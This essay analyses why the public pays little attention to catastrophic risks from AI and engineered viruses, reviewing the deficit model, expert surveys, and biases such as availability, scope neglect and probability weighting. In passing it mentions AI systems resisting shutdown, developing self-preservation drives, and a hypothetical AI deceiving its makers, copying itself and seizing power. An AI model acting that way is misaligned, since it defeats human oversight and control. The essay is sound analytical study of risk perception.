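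Some of the most useful facts are not known to anyone. GAO has recommended that a single federal body work out the total risk from laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, including privately funded ones, but by December 2025 the government had not acted on this. The eight experts GAO interviewed also disagreed, so a member of the public who learned as much as they know could still reach any of several views. Seven said that the most worrying gain-of-function research can pose safety and security risks, while the eighth thought others overstated them. They split four to four on whether the research had helped produce vaccines and treatments. One was sure beyond reasonable doubt that it had caused the covid-19 pandemic, but none of the literature GAO reviewed identified any illness or outbreak that had definitively resulted from it.

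### The deficit model and Wynne's sheep farmers

*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) traces the idea of measuring what the public knows about science to a US survey of 1958. The National Science Foundation began regular surveys in the late 1970s, and in 1988 the American Jon Miller worked with John Durant and colleagues in Britain on a quiz that later surveys around the world copied. Its questions include whether antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria (they don't) and whether the centre of the earth is very hot (it is).

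The public knew little of this textbook science. Scientists and governments already worried that people were turning against science and that funding cuts might follow. The quiz results suggested that people might oppose nuclear power and genetic engineering because they didn't understand them. If so, teaching them the science would bring their views closer to the experts'. This idea became known as the deficit model.

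The deficit model originally predicted that knowledge makes people calmer, whereas the knowledge-gap explanation for catastrophic risks predicts that it makes them more worried. Both claim that laypeople move towards expert opinion as they become informed. This gives a clear prediction for modified food, where scientists broadly agree, but a much vaguer one for AI. Someone who cites research on the deficit model to argue that education would raise concern about AI has to explain why knowledge would raise concern instead of lowering it.

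The sociologist Brian Wynne made the best-known criticism of the model in a 1992 paper, *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, about sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England. After the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, rain left radioactive caesium on the Cumbrian hills, and the government banned the sale of sheep from the affected area. Scientists said the ban would last about three weeks, based on how caesium behaves in clay soils. But the hills had acid, peaty soils, where plants kept taking up the caesium, and the restrictions lasted for years.

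The farmers knew no radiochemistry and would have scored badly on a quiz, but they knew their soils, their grazing and how their flocks behaved, which the scientists rarely asked about. They also lived near the Sellafield nuclear site, which had a serious fire in 1957, and many suspected that some of the contamination predated Chernobyl. Wynne argued that when such people doubt an expert, they are often judging the expert's institution by its record. Teaching them more physics would not have changed that judgement, and arguably should not have.

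This is a strong objection to treating distrust as ignorance. It is a weaker objection to the view that knowledge matters, because the farmers' advantage over the scientists was itself knowledge. Few people have that kind of advantage with advanced AI or virology, because few work with either. Wynne's point about institutions still applies, though. When a health department does not share its risk reviews, a citizen who is unsure whether to trust it lacks the information that would help her decide.

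### How strongly knowledge goes with attitudes

Allum and colleagues tested the deficit model using raw data from 193 nationally representative surveys in 40 countries. They ran the same analysis on each survey, controlling for age, sex and education, and pooled the resulting 499 estimates of how knowledge relates to attitudes towards science and technology.

The pooled effect was 0.08, meaning that a person whose knowledge is one standard deviation higher than another's has, on average, an attitude 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. Other things being equal, someone who knows more than 84% of people would be more favourable than about 53% of them. The effect is small, but it is hard to attribute to missed surveys. When the researchers added 200 imaginary results of exactly zero to allow for such surveys, the effect fell only to 0.05.

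The average also hides large differences between subjects:

| Knowledge | Attitude | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| General science | Science in general | 0.14 |
| General science | Genetically modified food | 0.03 |
| General science | Environmental science | −0.03 |
| Biology and genetics | Genetically modified food | 0.07 |

(The last three figures are sums of the coefficients that Allum and colleagues report.) General knowledge is almost unrelated to views on modified food, but knowledge of genetics is slightly more related. This favours a narrower version of the knowledge-gap explanation, in which the relevant knowledge is specific to the topic. If it holds for AI, knowing about instrumental convergence might affect people's opinions of AI risk, but they shouldn't be affected by knowing general science facts, such as whether lasers focus sound waves.

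Even then, the effect should be modest. Allum and colleagues do not claim that knowledge causes favourable attitudes, since people who like science may simply learn more about it. They also mention earlier work in which well-informed people held more extreme views of agricultural biotechnology, both for and against, a possibility also relevant to political division.

Sturgis and Allum partly defended the deficit model in 2004. Until then, its supporters had mostly used surveys and its critics had mostly used interviews and fieldwork, which made it easy for each side to ignore the other. Sturgis and Allum tested hypotheses from both sides with the same quantitative methods. They found that knowledge clearly mattered, but that it interacted with other influences in ways the simple model left out. I think that conclusion is about right. The critics showed that knowledge isn't the whole explanation,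 but the surveys don't support the view of some critics that it explains nothing.

But people are poor judges of how much they know. Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2019, *Nature Human Behaviour*) asked a representative sample of US adults how strongly they opposed genetically modified food and how well they understood it, then tested their knowledge of science and genetics. The more strongly people opposed it, the lower they scored on the test and the higher they rated their own understanding. The researchers found similar results in France and Germany, and for gene therapy, but not for climate change.

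The study establishes that self-rated knowledge can point in the opposite direction from tested knowledge, which is a problem for the Rasmussen figures and for much of the research on AI. Because the study's pattern did not hold for climate change, it may not hold for every scientific controversy, and we can't conclude from it that the people most alarmed about AI are the least informed.

### AI experts who have not met the arguments

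Severin Field's survey compares experts with one another, which avoids some of the problems of comparing specialists with the public. He asked 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning how well they knew eight concepts, four from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning.

| Concept | What it refers to | Experts who had at most heard of it |
|---|---|---|
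| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values reliably | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals leading to the same subgoals | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI do what a wiser humanity would want | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | The methods by which computers learn from data | 0% |
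| Logistic regression | A basic statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimization | A principle for fitting a model to data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent related probabilities | 41% |

(Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but according to his results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

Since 63% of AI experts had at most heard of instrumental convergence, most of the public has very likely never come across it. But experts specialise, so it is normal for them not to know some terms. The table shows that more than 40% of these experts were equally unfamiliar with two established ideas from their own field.

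The experts who were least familiar with the safety concepts were also the least concerned. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated negatively (−0.23) with the belief that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. The experts who agreed had published at a leading AI conference, yet they made the same assumption as laypeople who expect somebody to pull the plug.

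Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. That is possible, but the causation could easily run the other way. Researchers don't need to know about instrumental convergence to build an image classifier, so those who read the safety literature and learn its vocabulary may mostly be people who were already worried about AI. This would produce the same correlation between familiarity and concern, even if reading the literature had never changed anyone's mind.

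Self-selection makes this more likely. About 9% of respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field attended, and such people have usually chosen their work because they are concerned. On average, they disagreed very strongly that we can always turn AI off. Suppose that all of them knew about scalable oversight and none agreed with the statement. Then about 25% of the other experts who knew the concept would have agreed, instead of 15%. That is still less than 41%, but this group has only about 15 people, so the remaining difference could be due to chance. Excluding the safety researchers could also weaken the correlation of −0.23.

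The respondents were also self-selected. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% responded. Experts interested in AI safety were probably more willing to fill in a survey about it, in which case the true share who don't know the concepts is higher than the table shows. The effect on the correlation is harder to judge.

I am also not sure that a vocabulary test measures the right knowledge. In the same survey, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, although far fewer knew the term "instrumental convergence", so people can have roughly the right idea without knowing its name. If unfamiliarity with a subject discredits an opinion, sceptics can make the same argument against the more concerned experts, who knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

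#### The reading test

Field tried to change what the experts knew by randomly assigning each of them a short text to read between two rounds of questions. One text, by the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell, discussed fears about alignment. Another was *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies. A third came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of rapid AI progress in the near future. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, served as a baseline because it mentioned neither general AI nor extinction.

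The sceptics' concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four texts had similar effects. If lack of exposure were the main reason why the sceptics were unconcerned, the first three texts should have raised their concern noticeably more than the fourth. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

This is weak evidence against the strongest version of the knowledge-gap explanation. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect. The texts also took less than five minutes to read. Many of the experts would probably have known the basic warning already, and a brief repetition should have had little effect on them.

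Some of the written comments suggest plain disagreement. One respondent complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another said that the text extrapolated naively from a trend. These people understood what they had read and rejected it for a reason. The reason may be a bad one, but supplying the missing concept would not be enough to remove it. (Experiments that inform members of the public are larger and test more kinds of message.)

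### What studies of AI literacy add

Several recent studies have tested whether people with more general knowledge of AI see more risk in it. Researchers call this knowledge AI literacy, but they measure different things under that name, which is partly why their results disagree.

The closest to a direct test for the public is a US study of 403 people from October 2025 (Travis M., *Study Report*). Participants rated their own knowledge of AI and then their concern about 16 possible problems, from low-quality content to superintelligence. Self-rated knowledge was unrelated to average concern (the correlation was −0.06). Given the sample size, the true correlation in a similar population probably lies between about −0.16 and 0.04, so people who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI are unlikely to be much more worried than others.

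But the study relies on self-rated knowledge, which was badly misleading in the case of genetically modified food. It also averages concern about extinction with concern about plagiarism and online scams. Only ten participants called themselves experts, too few to test the knowledge-gap explanation's main prediction, which is about people at the top of the scale.

Studies that test knowledge objectively are more informative about literacy, though less so about catastrophe. In *Lower artificial intelligence literacy predicts greater AI receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it, although most people predict the opposite. The researchers propose that AI seems magical to people who don't understand it, and that they feel awe when it performs a task that seems to need human qualities. If so, learning how AI works would take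 away some of its appeal without necessarily making people more afraid of it.

Li and colleagues mention a study of ChatGPT that seems consistent with this. People who knew more about the chatbot saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended to see its benefits. Knowledge and experience may therefore shift people's views in different directions, which would be a problem for any survey that counts regular use as a sign of literacy.

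Other research links AI literacy with less worry. *Gauging support for autonomous delivery drones powered by artificial intelligence*, a survey from Singapore, cites work in which people with higher AI literacy were more accepting of AI and less anxious about it. *Acceptance and Readiness for AI Among United Arab Emirates–Based Health Care Practitioners* uses the deficit model, though it describes the model as "heavily criticized". It cites a study in which doctors who knew more about AI considered it more beneficial and less risky for diagnosing diabetes.

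These findings don't contradict the knowledge-gap explanation as much as they appear to. A doctor who understands a diagnostic tool should be less afraid of it if it works well, but understanding it doesn't teach her whether a much more capable system would resist shutdown. The questionnaires often have the same limitation. *A double-edged impact of AI literacy*, a study of consumers, measures literacy by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "I can evaluate the pros and cons of using artificial intelligence", and one of its statements about risk concerns unemployment. Someone could score highly on both the literacy and risk scales without having heard any argument about catastrophe.

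*The anatomy of AI implementation skepticism in Polish healthcare* combined a survey of health professionals with interviews, and the interviews may explain why so many of the correlations are close to zero. In the survey, self-reported knowledge of AI was unrelated to how many obstacles people saw to using it. The interviews suggested that real technical knowledge replaced one set of worries with another. People who understood the systems worried about error rates and legal liability, which hadn't occurred to the others. About half of the interview sources also described colleagues who claimed to know a lot about AI but understood it only at the level of popular science. A survey that counts or averages worries would miss the change in what people worry about, and one that relies on self-ratings would group these colleagues with the real experts.

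## Which errors of judgement affect rare catastrophes, and in which direction?

People who know more about AI are not reliably more worried about it, so the public's low engagement may come from how people judge what they already know. Yudkowsky made the best-known case for this in his chapter on cognitive biases, drafted in 2006 and published in 2008 in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that errors psychologists had found in the laboratory would also distort judgements about the end of the world. He acknowledged that nobody had yet run experiments on existential risk itself, so he extrapolated from studies on other subjects, including birds, floods and insurance policies.

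He mostly expected these errors to make people underestimate extinction risks. But psychologists have used much of the same research to explain why people panic over tiny risks. Anyone who blames bias for the public's low engagement therefore has to show that these errors lead people to neglect the risks from AI and pathogens in particular, not just that people judge rare events badly.

### Availability and the flood plain

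Psychologists call the habit of judging by remembered examples the availability heuristic. In the founding experiment, from 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether R is more common as the first or the third letter of English words. Most wrongly chose the first, presumably because words are easier to think of by their first letter. This result has not held up well. Tversky and Kahneman used only consonants that are more common as the third letter, and when Peter Sedlmeier and colleagues tested a wider range of letters in 1998, people's estimates roughly followed the true frequencies.

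Studies of danger support the idea better. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to estimate how many deaths each of 41 causes produces. People guessed too high for rare causes and too low for common ones, and they thought accidents kill about as many people as diseases, though diseases kill about 16 times as many. Some of this happens because people who are unsure of a number tend to guess towards the middle. But in a follow-up study, the errors correlated strongly with how often two newspapers reported each kind of death (0.85 and 0.89).

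These participants overestimated rare dangers, but Yudkowsky expects people to underestimate the risk of extinction. He relies on the work of the geographer Robert Kates, who studied flood plains in the early 1960s. Kates called the people living there "very much prisoners of their experience", because they seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the worst that could happen. Dams and levees can make this worse by stopping the small floods that would remind people of the danger. People then take fewer precautions, and the floods that do get through cause enough extra damage to raise the yearly average.

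Later data on insurance fit Kates's account. In a 2014 study of flood insurance across the United States, Justin Gallagher found that purchases jump in the year after a flood and then fall back to their old level. Purchases also rise about a third as much in places that didn't flood but share a television market with the flooded area. If people treat pandemics as they treat floods, covid-19 will not have prepared them for an engineered virus, because they will assume that no pandemic can be worse than covid-19.

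The effect of availability is harder to predict for AI. Nobody remembers an AI catastrophe, but many people remember films about one, and Yudkowsky complained that journalists cite the *Terminator* series as if it were a documentary. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), who extended his chapter to AI in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, accept that the heuristic could bias judgement in either direction. Someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may think AI more dangerous than it is, while someone who keeps hearing companies call their products safe may come to believe them. We can't tell which way availability biases people's judgement of AI risk until somebody establishes which examples they have in mind.

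### Scope neglect and psychic numbing

People who picture a catastrophe may still respond too little to its size, an error called scope neglect. In the best-known experiment on it, from 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups what tax increase they would accept to stop migrating birds drowning in oil ponds. The groups' mean answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

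Those answers need not be mistakes. A woman who can spare about $80 for the environment will offer about $80 however many birds are at stake. Complete insensitivity to scope also seems less common than the bird study suggests. Richard Carson reviewed such surveys in 1997 and found that most detected some response to scope.

But the response is often far weaker than the difference in scale. In one study that Yudkowsky cites, the stated yearly risk of death from chlorinated drinking water rose about 600-fold between versions of the question, and the amount people would pay rose fourfold. If payments kept growing at that rate, a risk ten times as large would attract about 65% more money. (The study varied each person's risk, so it tells us as much about how people handle probability as about how they handle numbers of deaths.)

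A similar idea, psychic numbing, is that each additional death moves us less as the total grows. David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested this in 1997 by asking people to value aid that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. People valued the aid less when the camp was larger. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that we feel deaths on a logarithmic scale, so that an increase from 10 million deaths to 100 million feels as large as one from 10 to 100.

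The camp result also fits a simpler habit of judging aid by the proportion of people it saves. In another study he recounts, people supported buying airport safety equipment more strongly if it would save "98% of 150 lives" (13.6 out of 20) than if it would save "150 lives" (10.4). Someone who thinks this way should be very keen to prevent human extinction, since that would save 100% of humanity.

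Scope neglect makes people's concern about large and small disasters too similar, but it doesn't determine how concerned they are overall. Someone who is terrified of plane crashes, and equally afraid of extinction, still fears extinction a lot. Scope neglect might therefore explain low salience better than low concern. The voters in *The Argument*'s poll who expected AI to wipe out humanity but ranked other issues higher may have felt that extinction was no bigger a problem than a recession, or they may not really have believed it would happen.

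### Underestimating exponential growth

An engineered virus would spread by doubling, and people tend to underestimate how fast a doubling series grows. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed participants short series of this kind and asked them to continue them intuitively. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

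If infections double every three days, 100 cases become about 100,000 in a month. Someone who sees 100 new cases in the first three days and assumes that cases will keep rising by 100 every three days expects 1,100.

This error has replicated well, including outside the laboratory. Economists have found it in people's estimates of compound interest. In March 2020 Joris Lammers and colleagues found it in Americans' estimates of how covid-19 was spreading, and helping people correct the error increased their support for social distancing.

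Unlike availability, exponential growth bias has a clear direction, because it makes people underestimate a process already under way. But it doesn't affect their judgement of whether anyone will release a virus, and most people would have to expect a release before they worried about an engineered pandemic. There is also little sign of the bias in views of AI, which Americans in the AIMS survey expected to progress very fast.

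### Is killing everyone much worse than killing 80%?

Later experiments studied extinction itself. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked these participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead.

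Parfit thought that the step from 80% of people dying to everyone dying was far worse than the step from no deaths to 80%, because survivors could rebuild but extinction would end the human future. He correctly predicted that most people would disagree. Among 213 British adults who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst, 23% judged the second step the greater loss.

Other participants answered altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider long-term consequences. In the last, if anyone survived, humanity would go on to have a very long future without war, crime or depression.

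| Version | British adults | US adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

(The percentages are the shares who judged the last step greater, among those who gave the expected ranking. The American result for sterility could differ from the original version by chance.)

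Schubert and colleagues conclude that people feel strongly for the victims, focus on the immediate deaths and neglect what comes afterwards. The zebra and sterility versions involve less immediate human suffering, and in those versions more people considered the loss of the whole population uniquely bad. People who did better on a test of resisting their first answer were also more likely to agree with Parfit.

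The 77% of British participants who judged the first step worse are not necessarily biased. With 8 billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills the remaining 1.6 billion. Someone who thinks that only people already alive matter, and who counts the deaths correctly, should say that the first step is worse. Many philosophers reject that premise, but this is a moral disagreement, and no experiment can show that the premise is wrong. Psychic numbing isn't needed to explain the answer either, because arithmetic also leads to it.

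The missing-information explanation doesn't fit very well either. The reminder said that humanity could recover from a catastrophe with survivors but would have no future if everybody died. Participants must have known that already. Since the reminder still raised the share from 23% to 50%, many had probably not thought about the future until someone mentioned it. This is a failure of attention, which lies somewhere between ignorance and bias. However, a few participants may have guessed what the researchers were after, because the instruction to remember the long-term consequences was in bold.

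The scenario with a very good future adds a claim that nobody can check. In a separate American sample, people expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected better thought extinction worse. Part of the disagreement with Parfit is therefore about what the future will be like. Even when the scenario included a very good future, 23% of the British participants and 33% of the Americans still thought the first step was worse. For most of them, the most likely reason is a different moral view.

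None of this explains much about low engagement. In that American sample of 183 people, 78% called human extinction bad. Asked on a scale from 1 to 7 how strongly it needs to be prevented, people gave an average answer of 6.0. Asked whether reducing the risk matters more than funding education, health care and social security, they averaged 5.4. People can think that extinction is only a little worse than losing 6.4 billion lives and still have good reason to want to prevent it. People devoted to reducing existential risk answered very differently, but the researchers recruited them through a newsletter for effective altruists and through similar groups. Parfit's argument is common in those circles, so they may have learned the answer after they joined.

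### Why the same research predicts alarm

In the 1970s psychologists wanted to explain why the public feared some technologies so much more than experts did. For *Rating the Risks* (1979), Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a business and community club, and experts to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The League members and the students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the experts ranked it twentieth.

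The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each activity kills in a year, while laypeople's ratings followed it only moderately. Laypeople's ratings depended much more on how much they dreaded the hazard and how likely an accident was to be fatal. Laypeople also considered how bad a disastrous year could be. Almost 40% expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, whereas the official Reactor Safety Study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. It isn't certain that the public was wrong, because Yudkowsky criticises the study for questioning experts in a way that tends to produce ranges that are too narrow.

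Slovic later grouped the qualities that frighten people under two headings, listed on Sacramento State's *Honors 101* course page. A hazard is *dreaded* if it is catastrophic, fatal, involuntary, increasing, hard to reduce and dangerous to future generations. It is *unknown* if it is new, delayed in its effects and poorly understood by science and by the people exposed to it. An engineered virus and an AI system that escapes human control each have nearly all of these qualities, so by this reasoning both should terrify people.

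Polls on AI roughly match this prediction, at least when the pollster names the danger. But the AI that people already use is voluntary, familiar and seems harmless. Whether the prediction holds therefore depends on what people picture when they hear "AI", because someone who thinks of a chatbot has little to dread.

#### Probability neglect

In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that people who feel strong emotions attend to how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. His main evidence is an experiment in which people said what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of receiving a short, painful electric shock. Between a 1% chance and a 99% chance, the median payment rose from $1 to $18 for the money, but only from $7 to $10 for the shock.

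His own experiment was less conclusive. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times higher, the mean payment rose by 173% for students who read a plain description and by 81% for those who read a gruesome one. He had predicted this pattern, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

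If people neglect probability, telling them that an AI catastrophe has only a 1% chance should do little to calm them once they are frightened. Disagreement among experts is unlikely to calm them either. Sunstein describes work by W. Kip Viscusi in which people who received conflicting information from government and industry gave more weight to whichever source reported the higher risk.

Sunstein concedes that people also neglect probability in the other direction, by treating small risks as zero. When people were told that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt, although the chance adds up to more than 1% over 50,000 trips. He also accepts that it may make sense to concentrate on the worst case when nobody can assign a probability. That arguably describes AI, where specialists disagree widely.

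#### Probability weighting

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles, gives the prediction of alarm a number. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, found that people choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are. For losses, they describe the weight that people give to a probability p with this formula:

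w(p) = p^0.69 ÷ (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

For a probability of 0.001 the calculation is

w(0.001) = 0.00851 ÷ 1.0114 ≈ 0.0084

A person who knows that a loss has a one in a thousand chance would therefore act as though the chance were more than eight times higher. (The weight describes her choices. Her stated belief could be exactly right.)

This figure is less reliable than it looks because it comes from 25 participants choosing between sums of money, none of whom faced a probability below 0.01. To the median participant, a 1% chance of losing $200 (an expected loss of $2) was as bad as losing $3 for certain, and a 1% chance of losing $400 (an expected loss of $4) was as bad as losing $14. According to *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), nobody has measured weights for probabilities under 0.01, so researchers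 have to extrapolate. With the formula above, people would overweight a one-in-a-million chance by a factor of about 70, compared with 2,000 under another published formula, which that paper uses.

Research on insurance is consistent with the formula. *Valuing insurance against small probability risks* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that people offer to pay more for insurance, relative to the expected loss, when the probability of the loss is very small. But laboratory experiments gave higher values than other methods, so the effect may be weaker in real life.

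Overweighting may not even be an error. Peters, Adamou and colleagues (2020), in *What are we weighting for?*, argue that the person making the decision is often more uncertain about the world than the scientist who is observing her. Suppose a scientist tells her that a danger has a 0.1% chance, and she thinks there is a 1.5% chance that his calculation is worthless, in which case the danger is as likely as not. Her overall estimate is

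0.985 × 0.001 + 0.015 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0085

which is almost exactly the weight that prospect theory gives. Her caution would be reasonable with a new technology.

### What people learn from nothing happening

Participants in those experiments read the odds. Outside the laboratory, people usually learn about a danger from what happens to them, and then the effect tends to reverse. For *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 Israeli students a set of gambles. Half of the students read a description of each gamble. The others could press two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid, before choosing one for real money.

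In the gamble most like a catastrophe, people chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had pressed the buttons.

The main reason was that the students stopped pressing the buttons too soon. The median student pressed about 15 times in total, or roughly seven times per button, and an outcome with a 10% chance fails to appear in seven tries 48% of the time. Across all six gambles, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would suggest.

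Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that people underweight rare events in decisions from experience because of sampling error, not a psychological bias. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that the effect goes beyond sampling error. A 2018 meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff and colleagues, covering more than 70,000 choices, found that small samples were the largest cause of the difference between decisions from description and decisions from experience, but that some of the difference remained when people had seen a representative sample.

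"Rare" in the 2004 experiment meant a chance of between 2.5% and 20%, so most people would have met the rare outcome if they had kept pressing. With real catastrophes they may not live long enough. A hazard with a 1% chance each year stays unseen for 50 years with probability

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

Most people who live for 50 years with a hazard that has a 1% chance of happening each year never see it happen. Those quiet years are only weak evidence of safety. Someone who began by thinking the yearly chance was equally likely to be 1% or zero should still put the probability that it is 1% at about 38%. Someone who relies on experience alone would put it close to zero. Human extinction is a more extreme case, because nobody alive to consider the question can have seen it, however high the risk has been.

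People learn about the risks of AI and engineered viruses through both description and experience. They read a warning, usually without agreed odds, and then live through another year without such a catastrophe. In experiments that describe a risk and then show repeated outcomes, people at first avoid the rare loss but tend to accept the risk after a few uneventful rounds. If the public responds the same way, concern would jump after a prominent warning and then fade.

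### Nuclear power and modified food

People can take improbable technological harm seriously, as they did with nuclear power and genetically modified food. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023, and European governments restricted modified crops for years although scientists broadly considered the food safe.

For nuclear power, nearly every mechanism predicts alarm. It had the worst scores on almost all the qualities that Slovic's group asked about, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima gave people examples to remember. Genetically modified food is more informative because the mechanisms predict different reactions. There has been no disaster to recall, and Americans have eaten it for about thirty years without obvious harm, so availability and experience both predict indifference. But Slovic's course-page table uses it as the example of an unknown risk,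 and unfamiliarity appears to have been enough to create opposition.

This opposition depends partly on somebody raising the subject, as does concern about AI. Sunstein's example is labels on genetically modified food, which provoke strong reactions in people who may not have been thinking about the matter.

The public response to laboratory-made pathogens is harder to explain. In theory they are as dreadful as nuclear power and as unfamiliar as modified food. Dread and unfamiliarity both predict alarm, but no movement against these pathogens has been as large as the anti-nuclear movement. One possible reason is the lack of an undisputed accident. Another is that people can't dread something they haven't heard of, in which case the explanation is missing knowledge. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) suggests a third. It examines why risks that experts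 consider minor can cause great public concern, and argues that psychology has to be combined with social and cultural processes. On that view, a hazard that no newspaper or campaign group takes up could stay obscure however frightening it is.

### Biases that favour belief in AI risk

Sceptics can use the same psychology to explain why some people believe in AI risk. One possible explanation is that added detail makes a story more convincing, even though it makes the story less probable. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 89% of 88 undergraduates judged that a politically active woman named Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yudkowsky describes business students who would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on one flight home from Thailand, while another group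 would pay only $7.44 for cover on the entire trip. A vivid account of how an AI system deceives its makers, copies itself and seizes power could impress readers for the same reason. If such a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole story has a 33% chance.

Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from a related error, in which people underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. If there are seven independent routes to extinction and each has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 52%, which is higher than most people would guess. So our intuitions will exaggerate the danger from AI if a catastrophe requires a long chain of events, and understate it if there are many separate routes. We can't use psychology to decide which description is better, because that depends on facts about AI.

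Asking for probabilities in per cent may also inflate the answers, because 1% seems a very small number and few people will think of writing 0.0001%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from a few per cent to less than one in a million when people answered in odds and saw examples of rare events. We should therefore be wary of any poll that reports a public estimate of a few per cent. The lower figure isn't necessarily right either, because seeing examples of very rare events also influences people's answers.

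Language may contribute too. Engineers and journalists describe software as wanting, deciding and trying, and someone who hears this every day may find it natural that a program would scheme against its makers. And for a person who works on the problem, it is gratifying to believe that the survival of humanity depends on one's own field. (That would be a motivated bias, like the ones that lead people to reject the subject.)

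These suspicions have the same level of support as the ones about neglect. Researchers have demonstrated most of the errors in other settings, but few have shown that these errors cause anyone's opinion of AI. Yudkowsky himself warns that every uncomfortable truth will resemble at least one known error, so a person who has learned the list of errors can use it to dismiss any claim.

### What a bias explanation has to specify in advance

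Davies and Roy-Stang note that psychologists have named more than 200 biases, some of them probably the same bias under different names, and they chose theirs for apparent relevance to AI. With so many biases, someone can always find one that fits. Neglect of a risk can be explained by saying that examples don't come easily to mind, and panic by saying that people dread it. Sunstein, in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, accepts that both neglect and hysteria come from the way people ordinarily evaluate risks, and he hopes to correct neglect by reminding people of cases in which things went wrong. That may be good advice, but a theory that can explain either reaction after the fact doesn't explain why the public neglects these risks instead of panicking about them.

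To avoid this, anyone who proposes a bias should first say which judgement would be correct, or at least what would make a judgement better, and which level of engagement the bias affects. They should also identify which feature of the hazard triggers the bias before looking at how the public reacts. For availability, this means deciding whether a film, a headline or only a real disaster counts as an example. The share of Americans who name AI unprompted as a cause of extinction has risen without any AI catastrophe, which rules out a version that counts only disasters but not one that counts headlines.

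Several of the proposed biases lead to predictions that could turn out to be false:

| Proposed bias | What we should find if it is at work |
|---|---|
| Past experience as a ceiling | People's estimates of the worst possible pandemic stay close to the toll of covid-19 |
| Exponential growth bias | Practice with doubling raises concern about outbreaks, most of all among those who had guessed lowest |
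| Reliance on experience | Concern falls steadily in the quiet years after a warning, even if nobody retracts it |
| Probability neglect | Frightened people who hear that the chance is 1% are barely more concerned than those who hear 0.01% |

Pollsters could fairly easily test whether scope neglect explains the low salience of AI. They could ask half of a random sample to suppose that experts agree on a 5% chance of AI killing everyone, and the other half to suppose a 5% chance of it killing 100,000 people. Everyone would then rank AI among other public problems. If the two halves ranked it about equally, scope neglect would be a good explanation. If the extinction group ranked it much higher, the number of deaths would matter to people, and the voters who told *The Argument* that AI would wipe out humanity probably didn't believe it firmly enough to change their priorities.

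## Do people reject the subject because accepting it would cost them something?

The availability heuristic and scope neglect affect people regardless of what they hope is true. But many people would also prefer that a catastrophic danger not exist. That preference could lead them to avoid reading about the danger, or to demand more proof than they would for good news, and they could end up sincerely unconvinced.

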